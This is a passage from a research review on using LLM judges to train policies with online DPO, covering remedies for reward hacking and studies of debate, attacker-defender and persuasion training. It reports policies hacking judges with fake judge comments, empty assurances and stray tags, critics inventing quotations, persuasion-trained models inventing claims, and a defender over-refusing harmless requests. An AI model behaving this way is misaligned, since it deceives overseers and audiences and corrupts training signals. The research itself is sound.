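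Zhou also used this method for training, with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented hacking but did not improve the policy's accuracy at maths. The method requires one full solution per problem, which the judge can reuse for all the policy's answers.

Having the judge answer first fails when the judge cannot do the task. In a programming test, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, then compared how often the judges approved the program they picked with how often that program worked. Answering first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters but widened it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion.

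In a game, the judge could choose its own move before seeing the policy's. This suits positions with one best move, but with a jack in Kuhn poker, a judge that had chosen to check would reject every bluff. Negotiation messages rarely match exactly, so the judge would have to commit to something narrower, such as the highest rent the owner should accept.

### Mixing in real results

Real results can correct a judge even when they cover only some of the training situations. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths, with the policy judging its own answers. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, but collapsed when training continued far beyond that point. The policy had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10 percent of the problems kept accuracy stable. With 1 percent,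 accuracy declined only slightly.

DPO would probably need a much larger share. Rentschler and Roberts rewarded the model with the log of the judge's probability of answering "yes". If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the reward drops from −0.1 to −6.9, so a few exposed wrong answers can have a large effect on training. A DPO pair records only which answer won, so it leaves out the size of that drop.

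Suppose an answer that uses a shortcut wins a share *p* of the judge's comparisons with ordinary answers, but loses every comparison that a real result decides. If the policy cannot tell the two kinds of situation apart, DPO stops favouring the shortcut only when real results label more than

$$1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

of the pairs. For a shortcut that wins 60 percent of the judge's comparisons, this is 17 percent of the pairs. For one that wins 90 percent, it is 44 percent. Giving pairs with real results more weight in the loss would have the same effect as adding more of them.

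The time needed to check a decision against game results depends on the game. A program can determine the result of a simple auction almost instantly, but a poker decision may need thousands of hands to average out luck. A small set of results also cannot correct errors that appear only in kinds of situations it doesn't cover.

### Checking facts by program

A program can catch some errors without using a judge. Wang gives an example in which a policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, but an arithmetic check would have caught the error. In games, a program can check that the move is legal, recompute the pot odds, and compare any quoted limit with the owner's instructions. These checks take very little compute, although extracting claims from free text may need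 another model, which can also make mistakes.

Requiring valid content is safer than banning known tricks. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first loophole a policy exploited, the policy soon found another. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but the policy had never relied on that pattern and exploited the same loophole as before. None of their 14 patterns contained a numerical answer, so requiring one would have stopped them all, though the policy could still have written a wrong number with a convincing argument. Similarly, a program that checks a negotiation can verify the figures but not whether a threat to leave was wise.

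### Training a critic alongside the policy

In debate training, a critic argues against each answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run. Each debate had four steps.

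1. A generator wrote a solution.
2. A critic read it and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six votes favoured the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both roles under different prompts and learned from both. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw only the generator's solution.

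| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

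That figure is uncertain because it rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. The statistical analysis also treated several solutions to the same problem as independent, which overstates the precision of the results. The lasting accuracy is the more useful finding because a developer without known answers cannot see when the baseline has peaked, whereas training too long with a critic did little harm.

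Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 percent of the way, nearly all did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator did not develop these tricks in debate, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

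Debate training took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. In preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, though it might take less compute.

### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, contained the problem, but they can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

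Even with these limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and raised petty objections to the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came only from votes against the generator, and late in training it rarely confirmed that a solution was correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate this behavior because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer, but they still consider the critic's tricks a major limitation.

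Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator rebut the critique recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to that of the normal judge with a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a generator and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge, found more serious exploitation. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in its final message. Kenton and colleagues note that the policy could already solve most of the study's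 easier problems, and suggest that this was why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

Accuracy could rise despite the unfair verdicts because critiques that lower every score by about the same amount don't change how the solutions rank.

To help a judge, a critic needs to catch errors that the judge misses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming and puzzle tasks without training the policy. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and tasks. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

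In a negotiation, the critic could point out the reply that would hurt the café owner most. But it cannot settle whether to bluff with a jack, because it could make true arguments against both bluffing and not bluffing.

### Limiting how the policy changes

A penalty on KL divergence (a KL penalty) keeps the policy close to the reference model. Gradient regularisation instead penalises steepness in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

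$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, *J* is its average reward from the judge and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm ‖∇*J*‖ measures how sharply the reward changes when the parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a trivial difference such as an extra bracket raises the score without improving the answer. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where the judge's scores are more likely to be accurate.

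To apply it, the program calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to reduce the gradient's norm. Both calculations use the same sampled answers, so this adds little time. In one experiment, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

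Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 policies on school maths with GRPO. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was weak but was given the correct answer. The table compares the effect of using this judge with that of using a program that checked the answers and their format.

| Policy and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, weak judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
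| 1.5B, weak judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, program | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, program | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The larger policy solved 37.5 percent of problems before training, but training on the weak judge without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve them. The policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Training on a weaker judge with gradient regularisation could produce the same accuracy as training on a stronger judge without it.

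The KL penalty helped here but did not stop the hacking that Liu, Yu and colleagues observed, possibly because the reference model is very unlikely to produce stray brackets and tags but may be more likely to produce a fluent bad answer. The penalty also slows useful learning, as the smaller policy's results with the program show.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation may favour a flat region where the judge is consistently wrong. A judge's steady preference for checking over bluffing probably creates such a region, because it does not depend on exact wording. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, while language models choose among discrete tokens.

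### Retraining the judge on new answers

Retraining can help a judge keep up with the policy's changing answers. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collected trusted labels during online DPO and used each new batch to retrain both the policy and a separate reward model. The updated reward model then labelled many more of the policy's answers.

In artificial writing and arithmetic tasks, Singhal and colleagues began training with 1,600 trusted pairs and added 1,000 to 4,000 more, while the reward model supplied 16,000 to 64,000 labels. Training on both kinds of labels reached a higher reward in two tasks than online DPO using the same number of trusted labels alone, and reached the maximum sooner in a third. They found that fresh labels were crucial for judging new answers accurately. Most of these experiments used a model with only 125 million parameters.

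They usually requested labels for the pairs with the closest scores. To catch reward hacking, a designer should also label some of the highest-scoring answers, because an answer that exploits the judge can outscore the other answer in its pair by a wide margin. In games, the labels can come from a solver or from the results of many games. In other domains, labeling takes experts' time, and labels from a stronger model would pass on that model's biases.

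### Stopping early

The easiest remedy is to keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out games. Rentschler and Roberts found that early stopping avoided the collapse in accuracy, but the judge's weakness remained, so the model would exploit it again with further training. In the DeepMind experiment, the baseline was less accurate than debate even when stopped at its best point.

Accuracy can keep rising after the policy starts hacking the judge, so the first sign of hacking is not necessarily the best time to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the policy was already fooling the judge substantially before accuracy on its training answers peaked. Much of the later rise came from less random sampling. In one combination, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points, while accuracy on the policy's most likely answers rose by only 3.5, which could have been chance. Less randomness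 could make the policy easier to exploit in a bluffing game, so the held-out measure should include exploitability or games against opponents that learn.

Picking the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky results, so the chosen checkpoint needs a second test on games not used to select it.

### Which remedies work with DPO

Any remedy that only changes the labels works with DPO without modification. Other remedies need a new way of forming pairs or a different loss.

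| Remedy | Use with online DPO |
|---|---|
| Stronger judge, several judges, judge answers first, checks by program | Unchanged |
| Retraining the judge, early stopping | Unchanged |
| KL penalty | Already present through beta |
| Real results | Need a large share of the pairs or extra weight |
| Critic | Needs separate pairs for answers and critiques |
| Gradient regularisation | Needs a new version, which nobody has tested with a judge |

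For debate, the judge would score each answer together with a critique, and the designer would pair answers to the same prompt by score. To train the critic, the policy would write several critiques of one answer, and the most effective would be the chosen response if it stayed within the word limit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used DPO to train debaters. If the true result is known, the designer could instead choose the critique that moved the judge closest to it. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained with a similar reward learned slowly.

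In a preliminary experiment, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions instead of voting on a single one. This is another reason to score answers separately and form DPO pairs from the scores.

Gradient regularisation is harder to adapt to DPO, whose gradient shrinks as the policy learns to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one, even if the judge chose wrongly. A small gradient would therefore not mean that the judge was accurate. Refreshing the reference model has a similar flattening effect in GRPO, but it did little for DPO in tests by Ackermann and colleagues. On a summarisation task, refreshes raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent under GRPO. Under DPO, they changed four models' win rates by less than 2 points in either direction.

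### An order for applying them

When game results or a solver are available, a designer can apply the remedies in this order:

1. Take labels from the results or solver wherever they are reliable, and use the judge only for the remaining situations.
2. Reject illegal moves and false figures by program before the judge sees an answer.
3. Test several judges on the policy's own answers and keep the most reliable. In positions with one best move, have the judge choose a move first.
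4. Train with a fixed reference model, and stop when held-out game results no longer improve.
5. If the judge's scores keep rising after that, label some of the newest answers with real results and retrain the judge.
6. Add a critic if the judge still misses mistakes that the policy can find. It comes last because it makes training slower and harder to balance.

Without game results, the order changes because there is less to correct the judge:

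1. Write situations with stated payoffs that resemble the real ones. Use some for training and keep the rest for testing.
2. Check facts by program, and have the judge commit to any limit or figure it can work out before it reads the answer.
3. Keep the first training run short, with a fixed reference model. Stop if results on the test situations fall or a second judge's scores start to drop.
4. Have experts label some new answers, including the highest-scoring ones, and retrain the judge before training further.
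5. Add a critic with a strict word limit, and have an expert check whether its objections are true.

If the policy does not improve on the situations with stated payoffs, a higher score from the judge is no reason to continue.

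## What happened when competing models were trained on a judge's verdict

No published study seems to have used online DPO with an LLM judge in a game that has its own result, such as poker or a negotiation with stated payoffs. Six studies come close. Among them, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters with a variant of DPO (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other with online DPO (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, 2025). He, Lai and colleagues trained players of small games with reinforcement learning, with part of the reward coming from a judge (*Strat-Reasoner*, 2026).

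The other three studies trained models to persuade or to reach goals in conversation. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained prosecutors to convince a model juror. *EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an adviser that suggests strategies to a dialogue model.

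| Study | Competition | Judge | Training method | Main result | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debates about short stories | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | DPO variant, two rounds | The judge picked the right answer 4 points more often | Frequent fresh sampling, a game result |
| Paulus and colleagues | Disguised requests against a defender | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | Online DPO | Successful attacks fell from 31.6 to 4.7 percent on one test | A game result |
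| He and colleagues | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, a cooperative card game | Qwen3-4B | GRPO-type | Kuhn poker score rose from about 71 to 94 and 90 | DPO, a judge as the main source of reward |
| El and Zou | Sales pitches, campaign statements, posts | GPT-4o-mini as 20 people | Imitation of winning messages | Small gains, usually with more deception | DPO, repeated sampling |
| Wei and colleagues | Prosecutor persuading a juror | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GRPO | More persuasion, over four times as many invented claims | DPO, a rival |
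| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Conversations with private goals | GPT-4o | Policy gradient | Goal score rose from 6.5 to 7.8 out of 10 | DPO, ground truth |

*InspireDebate* (2025) also trains debaters with DPO. Its preference pairs come from a dataset of debates ranked by an automatic score that covers both subjective and objective qualities.

### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen and colleagues gave two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a short story and a multiple-choice question about it. One copy argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a follow-up. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

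The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone advocate 72 percent of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time.

To form preference pairs, they sampled two speeches at each of one debater's turns and played out every branch. Two turns give four endings and three pairs: one pair of openings and a pair of follow-ups to each opening. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side over the endings that followed from it, so the judge assessed only finished debates and didn't have to predict how an opening would turn out.

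Ordinary DPO would have recorded only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference by training towards a target probability of preferring speech *y*<sub>0</sub> to speech *y*<sub>1</sub>:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0) - r(y_1)]\big),$$

where *r* is the reward and γ was 7 for debates. If one opening leads to an average confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.6, the target is σ(0.7), or 67 percent. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss on a single pair, this one has a minimum. With the study's beta of 0.5, and ignoring a small added term that rewards the chosen speech, the minimum shifts the log-odds between the two speeches by 7 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 1.4 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about four.

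Two versions that used a transformed confidence score beat plain DPO in 67 and 71 percent of debates. The final version, which used the confidence score directly, narrowly beat both.

The model went through two rounds of DPO. Each round added 7,512 preference pairs from the current model, then restarted training from the version that had only imitated earlier debates, using all the pairs collected so far. The fully trained model beat the imitation-only version 82.5 percent of the time. When two copies of the trained model debated each other, the judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often than before DPO, although the training did not reward correct answers.

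Training without an opponent had no such benefit. The researchers trained other copies as lone advocates, each arguing for an assigned answer. The judge sided with the trained advocate about half the time, up from 36 percent, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whereas the debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story after training, the advocates learned to repeat themselves, and 98 percent of the material quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first.

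The lone advocates had also partly learned to persuade one particular judge. Their win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.51 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o, compared with 0.98 for the debaters. Facing an opponent with its own evidence seems to make empty tricks less rewarding.

The debaters showed little sign of learning to reason about their opponent, though. The judge was equally accurate when each side gave only one speech and could not reply. When the judge read two lone advocates' speeches side by side, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for full debates. Most of the benefit came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers.

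The study is from 2024, and later work supports this reading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference and that one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Where debate helped, the share of bad answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected good answers about as often as before. Kenton and colleagues have since shown that a critic can keep accuracy from collapsing during online training.

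Debate does not help every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments, without training the debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of model judges did not do significantly better after debate, even with more members. Designers who add a debate therefore need to check that it improves their particular judge's verdicts.

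### An attacker and a defender

The study by Paulus and colleagues comes closest to the full method. An attacker model rewords a harmful or harmless request, and a defender model answers it. The defender should help with harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with safe, related information. The attacker succeeds when the defender mistakes one kind for the other.

The attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender writes two answers to each version. The judge picks the better answer to each version, giving two pairs for training the defender. It then compares the two winning answers to decide which version was the more effective attack, giving one pair for training the attacker. Both models learn with DPO at a beta of 0.1, and the cycle repeats.

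In Paulus and colleagues' training setup, the attacker's version of a harmful request wins if it gets the more helpful answer, and its version of a harmless request wins if it gets the more evasive one. A version that changes the meaning of the original request can never win. They decided against a zero-sum reward, in which the attacker would gain whenever the defender did badly, because the attacker could have won by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. They also kept the attacker and the defender as separate models, since a model that can write attacks when asked is unsafe to use as a defender.

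The judge compared answers because absolute safety scores are hard to check. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and a judge may use its scale inconsistently across contexts. Paulus and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies make absolute scores easier to exploit than a choice between two answers.

They tested this by changing one part of the method at a time. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak columns give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged the answers. On Arena-Hard, higher is better.

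| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 55.5% |
| Full method with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Attacker not trained to improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8% |
| Separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Answers sampled from the latest models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with separate scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 51.5% |

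The success rates of three automated attack methods that adapt to their target also fell against the defender, from 45–62 percent to 7–25 percent.

A second defender, based on Llama-3.1-8B, became safer but refused many more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which resemble harmful ones. The share it helped with fell from 99 to 70 percent. On another set of such requests, the share rose from 84 to 88 percent. Because a defender that refuses too much can look very safe, a designer should check for refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers.

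Separate scores were clearly worse than comparisons here, even though they had looked better in the training curves. This result conflicts with the earlier evidence that irrelevant features sway judges more when they compare answers directly, and with the DeepMind debate team's preliminary finding that a policy exploited a comparing judge faster. Differences in the tasks or the judges' prompts may explain this, and Paulus and colleagues don't claim that comparisons are always better. Both formats are worth testing on the intended task.

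DPO's large advantage over GRPO in the table may be due more to the judge's format than to the optimiser. The GRPO version used separate scores, and DPO with separate scores did about as badly as GRPO on HarmBench and worse on WildJailbreak.

The biggest loss came from sampling answers from the latest models instead of from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which the full method uses and which changes more smoothly. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the generator at every step worked well in chat and maths, but their policy had no opponent that was changing at the same time. A slightly older generator may help in competitive training.

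This game also avoids the problem that arises with bluffing in poker, where how often to bluff depends on how often the opponent calls. In the mathematical version of this game, the defender's best answer to a given prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. The attacker affects only which prompts the defender practises on. A judge that always prefers the same kind of answer therefore does no harm, provided it prefers the right kind. Because poker lacks this property, the success of online DPO in this game does not show that it would work in poker.

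### A judge that only checks predictions

Strat-Reasoner gives its judge a much narrower task. Two copies of Qwen3-4B play each other, one learning to move first and the other second. Before moving, a player writes down what it thinks the opponent was trying to do and now expects, what it intends to do itself, and what it predicts the opponent will do next. During training, the judge can compare these statements with what the opponent wrote and did.

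| The player's statement | What the judge compares it with |
|---|---|
| What the opponent intended last turn | The intention that the opponent wrote down |
| What the opponent expects the player to do now | The prediction that the opponent wrote down |
| What the opponent will do next | The opponent's next move |

The judge, an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B, rates each match from 0 to 1, and the average of the three ratings is the score for that turn. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks with a king, hoping for a bet. The second player, who holds the jack, writes that the first player has a weak card and expects a check in return, then bluffs and predicts a fold. The first player calls. All three statements were wrong, so the reasoning scores close to 0, and the bluff also loses two chips.

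The training method is a form of GRPO. It combines the game result with the judge's score in one *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly training reinforces an answer:

$$A_t = (R_t - \bar{R}) + 0.2\,\frac{S_t - \bar{S}}{\text{sd}(S)}.$$

*R<sub>t</sub>* is the total game reward from turn *t* onwards, and *R̄* is its average for that seat across the batch. *S<sub>t</sub>* is the judge's score, and the last term compares it with the scores of other answers sampled at the same turn.

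The study sampled two answers per turn, so the standardised score is +1 for the higher-scoring answer and −1 for the lower, however close their original scores (or about ±0.7, depending on how the program computes the standard deviation). This makes the judge's contribution much like a preference pair, although the optimiser is not DPO. The judge changes the advantage by at most 0.2, while a player wins or loses one or two chips in a hand of Kuhn poker, so the game result has far more influence.

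Training improved play in all three games, and some of the improvement carried over to larger, related games that the policy had not practised. Scores in the table are normalised, and two figures show the results when the policy moves first and second. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own.

| Game | Opponent | Before training | After training |
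|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Search program, 100 simulations | 65.2 / 69.6 | 90.8 / 81.8 |
| Kuhn poker | Equilibrium player | 70.7 / 70.2 | 94.0 / 90.5 |
| MiniHanabi | None (cooperative) | 58.5 | 80.2 |
| Connect Four, unseen | Search program, 100 simulations | 62.8 / 58.4 | 75.9 / 69.3 |
| Leduc Hold'em, unseen | Near-equilibrium player | 61.4 / 56.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| SimpleHanabi, unseen | None (cooperative) | 55.5 | 68.6 |

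The gains in poker shrank from 23 and 20 points in the training game to 9 and 10 in the unseen one. Against a stronger tic-tac-toe program with 1,000 simulations, the trained model gained 11 points moving first and 4 moving second.

The Kuhn poker scores cannot show whether the policy learned to bluff at the right rate. Against an equilibrium opponent, a second player that never bluffs scores as well as one that bluffs a third of the time. The scores are better evidence that the policy stopped making obvious mistakes, such as folding a king. Luck also affects the scores. Each comes from more than 500 games, and with 500 games the standard error is around 0.05 chips, about as large as the first player's expected loss in equilibrium.

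To see what the judge contributed, He and colleagues removed its score while keeping the structured reasoning. The policy then failed to rise above the baseline level in MiniHanabi. Adding the raw score without standardising it made training unstable and play worse. The weight given to the judge also mattered:

| Weight on the judge's score | Best MiniHanabi result (out of 4) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
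| 0.1 | 2.19 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 0.3 | 2.32 | 1.81 |

At 0.3, the policy improved and then lost much of that gain. The study attributes this to putting too much emphasis on matching the opponent's immediate reasoning and too little on the final result. All these tests used a cooperative game, where predicting a partner is a large part of playing well, so they do not show how much the judge added in poker.

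The narrow task suits a small judge, which only has to recognise when two short statements mean the same thing. It doesn't have to assess whether a bluff was wise, because the game results determine that over many hands. As a check, He and colleagues had five other models rate one pair of statements about a tic-tac-toe move. Their ratings ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, close to the judge's 0.90, but a single easy pair is weak evidence.

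The comparisons can still reward the wrong thing. A statement such as "the opponent wants to win" is vague enough to match almost any intention. The third comparison is also flawed because it checked every sampled answer against the opponent's next move in the game actually played. The opponent might have replied differently to an answer that chose a different move, so a sound prediction could receive a low rating. Comparing predictions only between answers that choose the same move would avoid this.

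A similar check could improve the café owner's rent rubric. Its third item is whether the reasoning predicts the landlord's reply, which a judge must assess before the landlord has answered. In simulated negotiations, the judge could wait for the reply and compare it with the prediction, instead of deciding whether the prediction sounds plausible.

### Models trained to persuade

In sales and politics, the audience decides who wins, which is a reason to take the reward from a judge that plays the audience. El and Zou tested what a model learns from such a judge. Their model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news event. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts on the messages and chose one.

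Training taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. A variant called text feedback also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts. Unlike DPO, neither method directly lowered the probability of the losing message.

The trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 percent of contests against their original versions. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content also became more common in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

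| Content | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

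El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 percent, but from a low starting point. When Qwen was trained by plain imitation, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by 57 percent, from about 9 to 15 messages in 1,024. That version won only 50.1 percent of its contests, so it became more deceptive without selling noticeably more. Populist rhetoric, the most common category, is not necessarily false.

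The persuasive gain carried over to real people in the one case the study tested. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), almost the same share as in the simulation. The rise in deception was less consistent. When the simulated audience had demographic profiles instead of biographies, the models' persuasive gains were about as large or larger, and misrepresentation and populism still increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

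The audience saw only the two messages, so it could not check claims about the product. Real customers can read reviews or return a watch case that turns out to be plastic. El and Zou suggest that feedback from real people might therefore discourage some made-up claims. They did not try DPO or test ways to prevent the deception.

Wei and colleagues found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning. They used records of trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. The policy wrote three messages arguing for conviction, and a model acting as juror output its probability of convicting. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

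With a sceptical juror starting at 0.1, Qwen3-4B raised the probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 steps. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. It invented fewer claims with a neutral juror starting at 0.5. The trained model also invented claims in situations outside its training, when it was persuading people to view a house or change their diet.

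Across 8,800 arguments, the tactics most closely associated with a large change in the juror's view included false information, misrepresentation and pressure to believe, but logical argument was also associated with a large change. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find. As training went on, the models also became worse at recognising their own invented claims, even outside the role of prosecutor, so some of these claims were not deliberate lies.

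Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rewarded the inventions when it served as the juror, but identified them when it later audited the arguments. The instructions and evidence available to a judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

The best remedy that Wei and colleagues tested combined telling the policy which tactics were acceptable, training it on a small number of honest examples, and deducting reward for misaligned tactics. Training it to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. With DPO, a designer could apply the penalty by never marking an answer as chosen if it contains an unsupported claim.

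The conversations in *EPO* show why progress is hard to measure without ground truth. An adviser model suggested a strategy before each reply. After the conversation, GPT-4o was given the final score and marked the suggestions that had mattered. These marks served as rewards in the adviser's training, which also included conversations between advised models. In difficult conversations, the average goal score rose from 6.5 to 7.8 out of 10. But GPT-4o also gave the goal scores, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to what GPT-4o scores highly.

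Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the adviser on online shopping and simulated household tasks, where the environment determines the score. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 1.0 to 3.7 points out of 100 beyond what imitation had achieved. These tasks have no opponent, so they cannot show how much of the improvement in conversation was real.

### What the successful designs share

In the three studies with the best results, something other than the policy's own argument constrained the judge's verdict. The debate judge saw quotes that both sides chose from the story. The safety judge was told whether the original request was harmful. In Strat-Reasoner, the judge compared predictions with real moves, and the game result supplied most of the reward. The simulated customers and voters, by contrast, judged from the messages alone.

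Deception increased in El and Zou's experiments even though the messages competed in pairs. A competing message helps only if it gives the audience a reason to doubt a false claim, but neither model saw the other's message, so it couldn't rebut any false claims in it. In the debates, replying to the opponent mattered less than the evidence each side presented.

Two of the successful studies also ruled out illegitimate ways to win. Paulus and colleagues disqualified attacks that changed the meaning of a request, and Strat-Reasoner ended the game with a heavy penalty after an illegal move. All three studies kept a judge's slight preference from having its full effect on a rapidly changing policy. The debate study used the judge's confidence to soften its labels, the attacker and defender learned from smoothed versions of themselves, and Strat-Reasoner gave the judge a small weight.

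These features are promising, but only some have direct evidence. The experiments on the moving average and the judge's weight changed one setting at a time. The other patterns come from comparing studies that used different models, tasks and optimisers.

In the café owner's case, a design along these lines would train the owner and the landlord as separate models, and a program would set their private limits. The program would reject any message that broke a limit or invented a fact. Each model would predict the other's reply, and the judge would check the prediction. The designer would compare offers by the rent finally agreed, averaged over several continuations of the conversation.

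A smaller experiment could test the harder case of bluffing. Paulus and colleagues' training loop would need few changes to work with Kuhn poker, whose exact equilibrium is known. Researchers could train one version on a judge's preferences and another on average payoffs, then measure how often each bluffs with a jack.

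## Testing whether the training improves decisions in games

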